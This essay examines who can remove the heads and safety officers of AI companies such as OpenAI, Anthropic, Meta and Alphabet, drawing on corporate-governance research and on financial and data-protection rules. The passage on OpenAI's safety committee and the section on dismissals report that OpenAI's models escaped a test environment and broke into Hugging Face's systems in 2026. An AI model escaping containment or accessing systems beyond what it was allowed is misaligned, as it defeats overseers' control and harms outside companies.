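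Investors generally welcome this kind of risk-taking, since a diversified shareholder can accept several failures for one large success. Lenders are less keen because they share the losses but not the gains. *CEO Contractual Protection and Debt Contracting* presents evidence that lenders monitor companies more closely and charge them more when the chief executive has an employment or severance agreement.

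People outside an AI company can't charge it more interest when it takes risks, as lenders can. Suppose a protected chief executive approves a project that will earn shareholders $200 million on average but has a 1% chance of doing $50 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $500 million. If the company would never have to pay for that damage, a study of shareholder value would count the project as a $200 million gain, although society as a whole should expect to lose $300 million.

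Job protection lets people do what they would otherwise be afraid to do, which for a chief executive often means making a large investment and for a safety officer may mean blocking one. These findings therefore don't imply that protection makes everyone reckless. The contract studies are some evidence for treating the two jobs differently, as supporters of protecting only overseers propose, but they are weak evidence about safety officers because they did not include any.

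### The dispute over staggered boards

Directors on a staggered board have stronger protection than chief executives, because Delaware law by default allows their removal only for cause. If the board is staggered so that a third of its seats come up for election each year, a challenger also has to win at two annual meetings to gain a majority.

Bebchuk and Cohen (2005), in *The Costs of Entrenched Boards*, found that US companies with staggered boards had a lower Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. The association was stronger when the company's charter, rather than its bylaws, established the staggered board. Shareholders can amend the bylaws on their own but not the charter, so one would expect this pattern if entrenchment lowered company value. NBER's 2005 summary of the same title describes the effect as several times larger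 than that of about two dozen other provisions favoring managers.

Companies choose whether to stagger their boards, which makes it hard to tell whether staggering lowers their value. Suppose companies with staggered boards have an average Q of 1.4 and other companies have 1.6. Staggering might have lowered the first group's Q by 0.2, or companies already at 1.4 might have staggered their boards because they feared a cheap takeover. Bebchuk and Cohen recognized this problem and called their evidence of causation only "suggestive".

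In *Staggered boards and long-term firm value, revisited*, Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2017) instead looked at what happened when companies changed their board structure. They found no sign that adopting a staggered board lowered value. Value rose at innovative companies and at those that depended heavily on relationships with groups such as employees or customers. They argue that protected directors can commit the company to long projects, which makes others more willing to invest in working with it. This is close to Kydland and Prescott's argument about promises.

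Following the same company over time removes fixed differences between companies, but not the effects of other changes within the company. A company might stagger its board just as it starts a promising project, and the project could then raise its value regardless of the board's structure. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Settling the Staggered Board Debate* (2017) presents work by a third group of researchers, who think the earlier studies left out important variables and the later one did not allow for how companies change. After correcting for both problems, they found no significant effect on company value in either direction.

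Court rulings can also help test causation, because individual companies don't choose when they happen. Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang, in *Staggered Boards and the Wealth of Shareholders*, used two rulings that came a few weeks apart. The first let shareholders weaken a staggered board by bringing the next annual meeting forward, and the second took that power away. Shares in the affected companies did relatively well after the first ruling and badly after the second, as we would expect if investors think staggered boards lower value. Yakov Amihud and Stoyan Stoyanov later reported that this result was not statistically significant under some specifications. Cohen and Wang (2017), in *Reexamining Staggered Boards and Shareholder Value*, replied that it held up in a wide range of further tests. Even if they are right, share prices over a few days reflect what investors expected rather than how the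 companies later performed.

The evidence doesn't support a confident claim that staggered boards help or hurt the average company. The effect may well differ between companies, and AI developers look more like the innovative ones for which Cremers and colleagues found a gain. But there is little support for the common argument that AI directors should be protected from impatient investors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (2016) reports that staggered boards were no more strongly associated with higher value at companies with more short-term investors.

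Fisman and colleagues (2014), in *Governance and CEO Turnover*, give a better reason for protecting directors. Shareholders may want a chief executive dismissed for bad results that were not the executive's fault, and a board that fears shareholders may comply. Fisman and colleagues found evidence that limiting shareholders' power over the board can improve its decisions about whom to dismiss.

Studies of staggered boards can reveal little about the effect of for-cause removal alone, because those boards also have slower elections. The 2015 ruling against VAALCO's for-cause clause makes the two effects harder to separate. Jones Day's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates For-Cause Removal Requirement for Unclassified Boards* (2016) recounts that VAALCO kept the clause, perhaps by accident, when it stopped staggering its board in 2009, and later invoked it against activist investors. According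 to the law firm Olshan, VAALCO warned the court that as many as 175 other companies might have similar clauses. Researchers might have used those companies to study for-cause protection without staggered elections, but their clauses were probably invalid too.

### Founders who control the vote

Even without a for-cause clause, a founder can be safer from removal than any of these directors. Some companies issue super-voting shares, which carry several votes each. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, he can outvote all the other shareholders with about 9.1% of the shares. He can then replace any directors who try to dismiss him, unless the company's charter gives others the right to choose them.

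Data on founders in general don't show how much voting control protects a founder's job, because they combine founders who control the vote with founders who own only a small stake. Jenter and Lewellen estimated that boards forced out 2.5% of founders a year and 3.1% of other chief executives, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Founders were about as likely as other chief executives to leave because of poor performance, but much less likely to leave for other reasons.

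Ownership seems to matter. Coates and Kraakman (2010), in *CEO Tenure, Performance and Turnover in S&P 500 Companies*, found that tenure patterns differed between chief executives with large personal shareholdings and those with smaller ones. But a large shareholding gives a chief executive more money at stake as well as more votes. Super-voting shares can give him control while other shareholders bear most of the financial losses, so he has less reason to step aside when he is doing badly. A for-cause clause would not help those shareholders, because he would still control the board that had to enforce it.

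## Who can remove the head of an AI company

OpenAI's board could remove Sam Altman as chief executive at will, without anyone else's agreement, and he had no super-voting shares to protect him. The board dismissed him on November 17, 2023. Four days later he had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving.

### Altman's dismissal and return

OpenAI was then a nonprofit whose board also governed its for-profit subsidiary. The subsidiary's investors elected none of the board's members, and even Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat. The board had six members: Altman, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman. They also removed him from the board and Brockman as its chairman.

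*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts the board's public explanation that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors gave no examples. Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff, and nearly all of them signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned. Sutskever signed it too, three days after voting for the dismissal.

Investors also wanted Altman back. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who criticized the restructuring, cites a Reuters report that some investors were considering suing the board. Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

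No law required the directors to give way. They could have kept Altman out and governed a company with almost no staff. Instead they agreed to a new board, and Altman returned as chief executive, at first without a board seat.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. According to Stokel-Walker, the review blamed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review added that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The old directors had acted without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Directors appointed in the deal that brought Altman back oversaw the review, and OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders can't check how the reviewers weighed the evidence.

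More evidence came out in 2026 at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk, another co-founder, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. According to Fortune (2026), former directors testified that Altman had misled them. Their testimony gave some support to the board's claim, made two and a half years earlier, that he had not been "consistently candid". The jury ruled against Musk on May 18, but it did not have to decide whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

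### Why the board lost

Some people have concluded that the OpenAI board's power existed only on paper. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites OpenAI as a warning against assuming that a company's real power structure matches its documents. On this view, engineers whom a rival would hire at once, and the investor willing to hire them, decided whether Altman kept his job, and a different removal standard would not have changed that.

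The other view is that the directors had real power and used it badly. They gave a reason that nobody could check. They had no permanent successor ready, and the interim chief executive they appointed, Mira Murati, soon supported Altman's return. They had apparently not sought support from Microsoft or senior staff, so when the employees' letter arrived, almost nobody with influence had heard the case against Altman from the directors themselves.

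The second view fits the details better. If the former directors could describe in 2026 how Altman had misled them, they could probably have described some of it in 2023. They needed to persuade only enough employees to keep the company running. But even good reasons might not have outweighed what each employee expected to lose on the share sale. We can't tell from this episode how many people would have stayed if the board had explained the dismissal well, because it didn't.

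Misleading the board would count as misconduct under many for-cause clauses, though perhaps not under the narrow definitions in executives' contracts. To remove Altman for cause, the directors would have had to collect examples and let him answer them. This might have won over some of the staff or shown the directors that their case was weak, but it would also have given Altman several weeks to organize the same revolt while he was still in charge.

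A for-cause standard would therefore have given the board better reasons for removing Altman, but it would not have won the board more allies. The directors could have held an inquiry anyway, since removal at will allows one without requiring it. They also acted with the speed that defenders of removal at will value, but this seems to have hurt them because they dismissed Altman before preparing for what would follow.

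### OpenAI's rules since October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to object in return for commitments. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove them. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation can replace directors "at any time", which amounts to removal at will.

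The memorandum has no separate rule for the chief executive. The company's board can presumably dismiss him at will, as is usual in Delaware. If it refuses, the foundation can replace the directors with people who will dismiss him.

Shareholders, as well as the foundation, can remove directors. Not For Private Gain found in the company's certificate of incorporation that this takes a two-thirds shareholder vote, though shareholders other than the foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. After the restructuring, the foundation held 26% of the shares and Microsoft roughly 27%. If the foundation opposed a removal, shareholders would therefore need about 90% of the remaining shares, which they could not reach without Microsoft. Even if they succeeded, the foundation would appoint the replacement. The possibility of removal could still make a director hesitate to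 put safety ahead of profit, but shareholders would struggle to take over the board.

A bigger weakness is that the foundation and the company have mostly the same directors. When OpenAI restructured, the computer scientist Zico Kolter was the only foundation director who stayed off the company's board. Two new directors joined both boards in July 2026. In September the foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who, like Kolter, attends the company's board meetings only as an observer. If nobody else has left, nine of the foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, sit on both boards.

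If the company's board supported Altman in a dispute over safety, the foundation could overrule it only if several people who sit on both boards voted against him as foundation directors after supporting him as company directors. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. Directors on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, which may help them notice a conflict of interest but gives them no reason to resolve it in the foundation's favor.

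Not For Private Gain points out that if most foundation directors are loyal mainly to the company, their removal power will chiefly protect them from large shareholders. A rule meant to make the company's directors accountable to a charity would then entrench them. The best argument for overlap between the two boards is OpenAI's, that it avoids fragmented governance. A foundation board with no company insiders might know too little to judge a chief executive, and the 2023 directors had trouble doing so even though their board included Altman and two other senior people from OpenAI.

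The attorneys general provide an outside check. The foundation's directors owe duties to its mission and to the public, and the attorneys general can take action if they keep company directors who undermine that mission. The foundation must also give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to give up its sole right to appoint the company's directors. But a state official is unlikely to learn of a dispute over a release in time to affect the outcome.

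These rules could change when OpenAI sells shares to the public. Fortune quotes one expert who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement because the company's structure was hurting its valuation. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls on the company to confirm that the foundation would keep its powers after a public offering.

### The committee that can halt a release

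A chief executive matters less to safety if someone else can stop a dangerous release. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. But under the memorandum, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The company's directors must also set aside shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions.

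The memorandum names Kolter as the committee's first chair and requires the chair to be a foundation director who is not on the company's board. It sets no standard for removing him. If he were holding up a release, a majority of the foundation's board could presumably replace him, and most of that majority would also be directors of the company. The memorandum requires the foundation to give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority but not of a change of chair, although replacing a strict chair with a lenient one could have much the same effect.

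A foundation director who voted to replace Kolter purely to speed up a release would probably breach her duty to the mission. The breach would be hard to prove, because she could say she had lost confidence in his judgment.

At the Musk trial, Kolter testified that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more information had also delayed other releases, and that he had met no pushback. This sworn testimony is the best public evidence that the committee has used its power, but Kolter did not explain which models he meant or how the delays affected OpenAI. The accounting oversight board in the study by Jones and colleagues also looked secure for eight years, until someone had a reason to remove its members. Delays that nobody resisted can't show what would happen to Kolter if he blocked OpenAI's most important release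 of the year.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain asked whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures, and whether the committee had played any part in the decisions that led to the break-in.

The memorandum may not guarantee that the committee hears about such problems. It entitles the chair to the safety information that the company's board receives, so if managers keep a problem from the board, this clause gives the chair no right to learn about it.

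Critics also doubt that the committee has enough support. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to support their oversight. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Under the memorandum, if the foundation and the company disagree about what staff and resources the foundation reasonably needs, the foundation's board decides. A protected chair with no staff would be in much the same position as an agency head whose budget a minister has halved, though the chair's own board could provide the resources.

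### Anthropic's trust, founders and employees

Anthropic divided the power to choose directors among several groups before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which generally lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The company's seven co-founders jointly control a single Class F share. According to Anthropic's October registration statement, that share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

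Public shareholders have Class A shares, with one vote each. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that these shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". They gain influence only if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, because its votes then split in the same way as the public's.

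The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that under the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They have to act through the directors they choose. If dismissal requires an ordinary majority, the four Class T directors could remove Amodei as chief executive without the founders' consent. The founders could still use their votes to keep him on the board.

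The trust has only limited control over one of those four directors, however. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report on the filing, one of the four is a "designated" director. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its holder without cause, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. KSL reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee.

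Suppose the trustees want to replace Amodei because he insists on a release they think is dangerous, and the three directors whom the founders elect support him. The trust then needs the votes of all four of its own directors. It can replace three of them at will if they hesitate, but the employees may decide whether the fourth, the designated director, stays. The vote on Amodei could then depend on her. Anthropic's employees therefore have a formal vote that might settle such a dispute, whereas OpenAI's rules gave its staff no formal role when they revolted.

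The employees' vote might stop reckless or badly informed trustees from taking over the company, and the trustees would have to explain themselves to the staff before acting, which OpenAI's directors failed to do. But employees usually own shares and may side with the chief executive for financial reasons. The rule also gives the trust a reason to allege misconduct when its real complaint is about a director's judgment, because a removal for cause avoids the vote.

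A vacancy can also weaken the trust by taking away its board majority. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted that the directors it had appointed became a majority of the board in April 2026. One of them resigned in May, and the seat was still empty in late October, leaving three trust-appointed directors and three others. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post about the rules before the offering, explains that the chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. He would clearly have one in a vote on his own dismissal, but a three-three tie would presumably leave him in office anyway.

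It is less clear how Anthropic would settle a dispute over a single release. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, saw no explicit requirement in the prospectus that executives defer to the board on such decisions. If executives don't need the board's approval, the company could release a model before the trustees finished replacing a director.

### Who can remove the trustees?

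The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, which should make it easier for them to oppose investors. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Trustees who answered to those investors might soon share their impatience.

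But trustees who don't answer to investors may not answer to anyone else. According to loops, they serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They can therefore remove a colleague at the end of her year by not re-electing her. Whether they can dismiss her sooner, and on what grounds, depends on the trust agreement, which was not public in early October 2026. Annual terms also limit the trustees' independence from one another. With four trustees in office, as in late October, a trustee who wants another year may need to stay on good terms with the other three.

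Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, which he thought could either preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Their successors, including the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, have reputations that don't depend on Anthropic, so losing the seat would do them little harm. That probably makes them harder to intimidate, though it may also make it easier for them to resign than to fight.

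Shareholders can't pick trustees, but they have had a way to end the trust arrangement. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's lawyers, says a supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow as the company's technology became more powerful. Fortune describes a paper that treats this power as a key difference from OpenAI, where investors can't vote to abolish the foundation.

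The most recent reports put the threshold at 85%. 凤凰网 reports that after the founders' special voting rights end, the trust continues until 85% of ordinary shareholders vote to end it or the trust withdraws with the board's approval. This account leaves open whether shareholders could hold such a vote while the founders still have those rights. Shareholders therefore probably still have a way to dissolve the trust, but the October reports predate the offering and don't establish the final terms.

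An 85% threshold would be very hard to reach. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven founders together own about a tenth of the company. If every share counted equally, they would need only about another 5% to block a vote to end the trust. But they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% and in need of many more allies. The founders' Class F share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it, and the founders can choose to give up control ten years after the offering.

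If the trustees became complacent about risk, shareholders who were making money would have little reason to vote them out, and the public would have no vote. The shareholders' power seems most likely to matter when the trust is costing them money, which is also when the public may most need the trust.

### SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet

Other large AI developers rely on more familiar forms of founder control. The strictest is at SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company xAI. Musk can be removed only with the votes of Class B shares, and he holds most of them. If SpaceX's directors decided that he was about to release a dangerous model, they could object or resign, but they couldn't dismiss him.

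Mark Zuckerberg has nearly as much protection at Meta, though it works differently. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* lists him among the founders with super-voting rights. His shares carry about 60% of the votes, according to Meta's recent proxy statements, the documents a company sends shareholders before a vote. Meta's board can dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then elect new directors who would reinstate him.

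That short delay might still be useful. OpenAI's directors kept Altman out for four days, and a hostile board at Meta could cancel a release in less time. But its directors would have to expect to lose their seats, and Zuckerberg could restart the release once he returned.

Sundar Pichai is chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company, but its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of the shareholder votes. If they agree, they can elect directors who will dismiss him. In practice, no one has that power over Musk or Zuckerberg. Alphabet's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its own chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whom Alphabet can presumably replace at will.

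Page and Brin could also protect a careful chief executive from impatient investors if they favored caution. Public shareholders can't make them favor it, or outvote them if the two founders change their minds.

None of these companies appears to need cause to dismiss its chief executive, so they differ in who holds the power to do it. The table assumes the usual rule that a board can dismiss a chief executive at will unless the company's documents provide otherwise.

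| Company | Who can remove the chief executive | Grounds required | Who can remove the remover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board | None | The foundation can remove the company's directors at any time. Two-thirds of shareholders can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in 12 months. The memorandum sets no rule for removing the foundation's own directors. |
| Anthropic | The board, on which the trust fills four of seven seats | None | The trust can remove its four directors, but employees may get a vote on one of them. The founders' votes control the other three seats. Trustees elect one another each year, and October reports describe an 85% shareholder vote to end the trust. |
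| SpaceX (xAI) | Class B shareholders, which in practice means Musk | None, but Musk would have to agree | Nobody, while Musk holds most Class B shares |
| Meta | The board | None | Zuckerberg, who is the chief executive |
| Alphabet | The board | None | Page and Brin, if they vote together |

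## Removal rules for safety officers inside companies

A chief executive who is hard to remove may be able to dismiss the company's safety officers at will. Anthropic's and OpenAI's main safety policies both describe in some detail what their safety officers do, but neither limits the chief executive's power to dismiss them.

### Who holds safety authority now

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July makes one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for approving decisions to develop or deploy models, interpreting the policy and receiving reports of breaches. The officer and the chief executive together "make the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate, then send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

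The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. If both must agree, the officer has a veto, but a chief executive who can replace the officer can get around it. Some decisions depend heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. For those, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report, so replacing the officer would not be enough to get the decision approved.

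Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, took over the post in October 2024. A co-founder with a say over the founders' special voting share is much harder to push out than an ordinary employee. But Kaplan was also the company's chief science officer, so he was checking work that he helped lead.

At OpenAI, a committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends whether to release a model, under the company's April 2025 policy on catastrophic risks, the *Preparedness Framework*. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints its members for one-year terms and makes the final decision. He can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A member who wants a second term has a reason to please him, but he has little reason to dismiss anyone, because he can ignore the group's advice.

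These arrangements may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. In May, OpenAI had published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European rules. That policy makes two legal entities responsible for compliance and names no individual safety officer. Not For Private Gain points out that it also omits the advisory group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

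The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, asks larger companies to make at least one senior executive responsible for monitoring risk. That executive must not also run research or product development. Relying on Kaplan for this role while he led Anthropic's research would seem to conflict with the code, though the company could appoint someone else.

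The code calls for companies to give their risk staff enough people, money, information and computing power. It also lists "sufficient independence" among the signs of a healthy risk culture. But it has no rule about who may dismiss the risk executive.

### Dismissals and disputed departures

Most publicly documented disputes happened at OpenAI. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The company accused him of leaking information. Aschenbrenner said in an interview that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety, which he had shared with three outside researchers after removing the sensitive parts. He also said the company told him he would have received only a warning if he had not sent the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said the concerns he raised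 had not led to his departure.

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in January 2026. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. According to The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*, the company told her it was firing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired* reports that the company said the decision was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

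The largest dispute began around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two had helped investigate how OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a software company. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that examined OpenAI's records of the break-in. He wrote that the company dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang wrote that the company dismissed her for accessing an executive's email.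 She said she had once needed the access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI said in a statement that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of its policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told NPR that all three researchers had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

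Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but that has not happened. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four outside groups that would assess the company's safety work from the inside. This counts against the idea that OpenAI wanted to exclude METR, but it doesn't settle whether the three researchers broke the rules.

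In each case the company alleged misconduct rather than poor judgment about a risk. A for-cause standard would therefore have allowed all of these dismissals if the allegations were true. The employees needed a fair procedure more than a stricter list of grounds. A written charge, a chance to answer it and a decision by someone outside management would have made it much easier to tell a real breach from a pretext.

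Safety researchers may be especially exposed to this kind of allegation. They see sensitive material and often have good reasons to talk to outsiders, so a manager who wants to find a breach of the rules has a lot to examine. But a company can't keep dangerous information secure if it can't dismiss people who mishandle it.

OpenAI features often in these stories, but that doesn't prove other companies treat safety staff better. Its former employees may be more willing to talk. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. These agreements may have kept earlier disputes from becoming public. Anthropic now promises not to use such agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

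### Rules for funds, banks and data protection

Other industries have faced the same problem of an employee whose job is to obstruct the company. Their rules mostly require a second body to approve the employee's removal, without specifying the grounds for it.

The clearest example is Rule 38a-1, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted for investment funds in 2003. Each fund must have a chief compliance officer, who makes sure the fund follows securities law. She can be removed from her responsibilities "by action of (and only with the approval of) the fund's board", including a majority of its independent directors. Suppose a board has seven members, of whom four are independent. Removal needs four votes, including at least three from independent directors, so any two independent directors can block it even if the other five members support it.

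The rule also restricts some ways of pressuring her without removing her. The board and its independent directors must approve her pay. She must meet the independent directors at least once a year without management present. Nobody at the fund or its investment adviser may "coerce, manipulate, mislead, or fraudulently influence" her in her work.

Banks in the European Union follow a similar rule. Under Article 76(5) of the Capital Requirements Directive, the head of risk management "shall not be removed without prior approval" from the management body in its supervisory function (the directors who oversee the executives). The risk head must also be able to report to those directors without going through the chief executive.

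The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for banks. Its 2015 governance principles say that the board or its risk committee should approve a chief risk officer's dismissal and "other changes" to the position. They also say that the bank should disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. If a company has something to hide, having to explain the removal to a regulator may deter it more than needing approval from a friendly board.

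Data protection law restricts the reasons for a dismissal. Many organizations that handle personal data in the EU must appoint a data protection officer to advise them on the law. Article 38(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids an employer to dismiss or penalize the officer "for performing his tasks", or to give the officer instructions about those tasks.

European regulators' guidance on the article gives an example much like a dispute over an AI release. An officer thinks a plan for using personal data carries a high risk and advises a formal assessment, but her employer disagrees about the risk. The employer may reject her advice but may not dismiss her for giving it. It may still dismiss her for unrelated reasons, such as theft or harassment.

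An employer can dismiss an officer for her advice and give another reason. German law makes this harder by requiring "just cause" for any dismissal of an officer whose appointment is compulsory. Two employers challenged the German rules before the EU's Court of Justice.

In the first case, decided in 2022, the engineering company Leistritz had dismissed the head of its legal team about five months after also making her its data protection officer. It said it was restructuring and would outsource both jobs. The Court held that a country may protect officers more strongly than the GDPR does, as long as this doesn't defeat the regulation's purpose. For example, a country may not force an employer to keep an officer who is no longer qualified or doesn't do the work. Germany's Federal Labor Court then held the dismissal invalid because the restructuring did not count as just cause.

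The second case, X-FAB Dresden, concerned an officer who also chaired the company's works council, a body that represents employees. In 2023 the Court again accepted the German rule, but said that an officer must not hold another post in which he decides why and how the organization uses personal data. An officer with such a conflict can't be independent, so a rule that protected him from removal would defeat its own purpose. The same reasoning would cause problems for an AI company whose safety officer also leads its research.

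| Rule | Whose consent a removal needs | Limits on the grounds | Protection short of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US funds, Rule 38a-1 | The board, including most independent directors | None | Board approves pay; ban on coercing or misleading the officer |
| EU banks, Article 76(5) | Directors who oversee the executives | None | Direct access to those directors |
| Basel principles | The board or its risk committee | None, but the bank should discuss its reasons with the supervisor | Board approves pay, budget and other changes to the post |
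| GDPR, Article 38(3) | Nobody's | Not for performing her tasks | Ban on penalties and instructions |
| German data protection law | Nobody's | Just cause | Covers her employment as well as the post |

An AI company could copy any of these rules into its own policy. A consent rule is probably the easiest to use in a dispute about risk, because directors can consider whether the officer is good at her job without fitting their answer into a legal category. But they can approve her removal for a bad reason. The GDPR rule forbids dismissing an officer for doing her job, but it protects someone who only gives advice. An employer can tolerate an adviser it dislikes more easily than an officer who can stop its most important product.

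Requiring the board's consent to remove a safety officer would offer little protection at Meta, where the directors owe their seats to Mark Zuckerberg. Anthropic could require approval from a majority of the directors chosen by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI could require the consent of its foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

### Does an officer's standing make a difference?

Banks provide the best evidence, because the financial crisis tested many of them at once. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) uses an index to measure how strong and independent risk management was at large US bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if she was a senior executive and among its best-paid people, if her pay was closer to the chief executive's, and if the board's risk committee was experienced and met often.

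Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans, a lower risk of extreme losses and better returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that US banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had higher share returns and return on equity during the crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More conventional measures of good governance mostly didn't help, and some were associated with worse results.

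Both studies have the same weakness. A cautious board may give its risk officer high status and also avoid risky loans, and the bank would then do well in a crash even if the officer had no influence. Neither study measured protection from dismissal. The studies therefore support giving safety officers seniority and a direct line to the board, but they support protecting officers from dismissal only to the extent that it helps them use that seniority and access.

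Paul Moore's case shows what can happen to an officer without protection. Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank. He said he had warned its board in 2004 that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of control. James Crosby, the chief executive, dismissed him later that year and replaced him with a sales executive who had never worked in risk management. Moore sued and accepted a settlement that barred him from speaking publicly. The bank nearly collapsed in 2008 and needed a takeover and a government rescue.

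Moore described his allegations to a parliamentary committee in February 2009. Crosby, by then deputy chairman of Britain's financial regulator, resigned from that post the next day but said the allegations had no merit. HBOS pointed out that KPMG had investigated them in 2005 and rejected them. Critics replied that KPMG was also the bank's auditor.

A rule requiring the board's consent might not have saved HBOS. The board accepted KPMG's findings, so it might well have approved Moore's dismissal if Crosby had had to ask. Moore's warnings were also largely about sales to ordinary customers, while most of the losses that sank the bank came from elsewhere, especially corporate lending. A rule like Basel's, which would have required the bank to explain the dismissal to its supervisor, seems more likely to have made a difference, but only if the regulator had been willing to challenge a successful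 bank.

### Why whistleblower law doesn't fill the gap

Legislators have done more to protect AI employees who report a danger than those who act on one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees for disclosing information. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it applies to safety officers.

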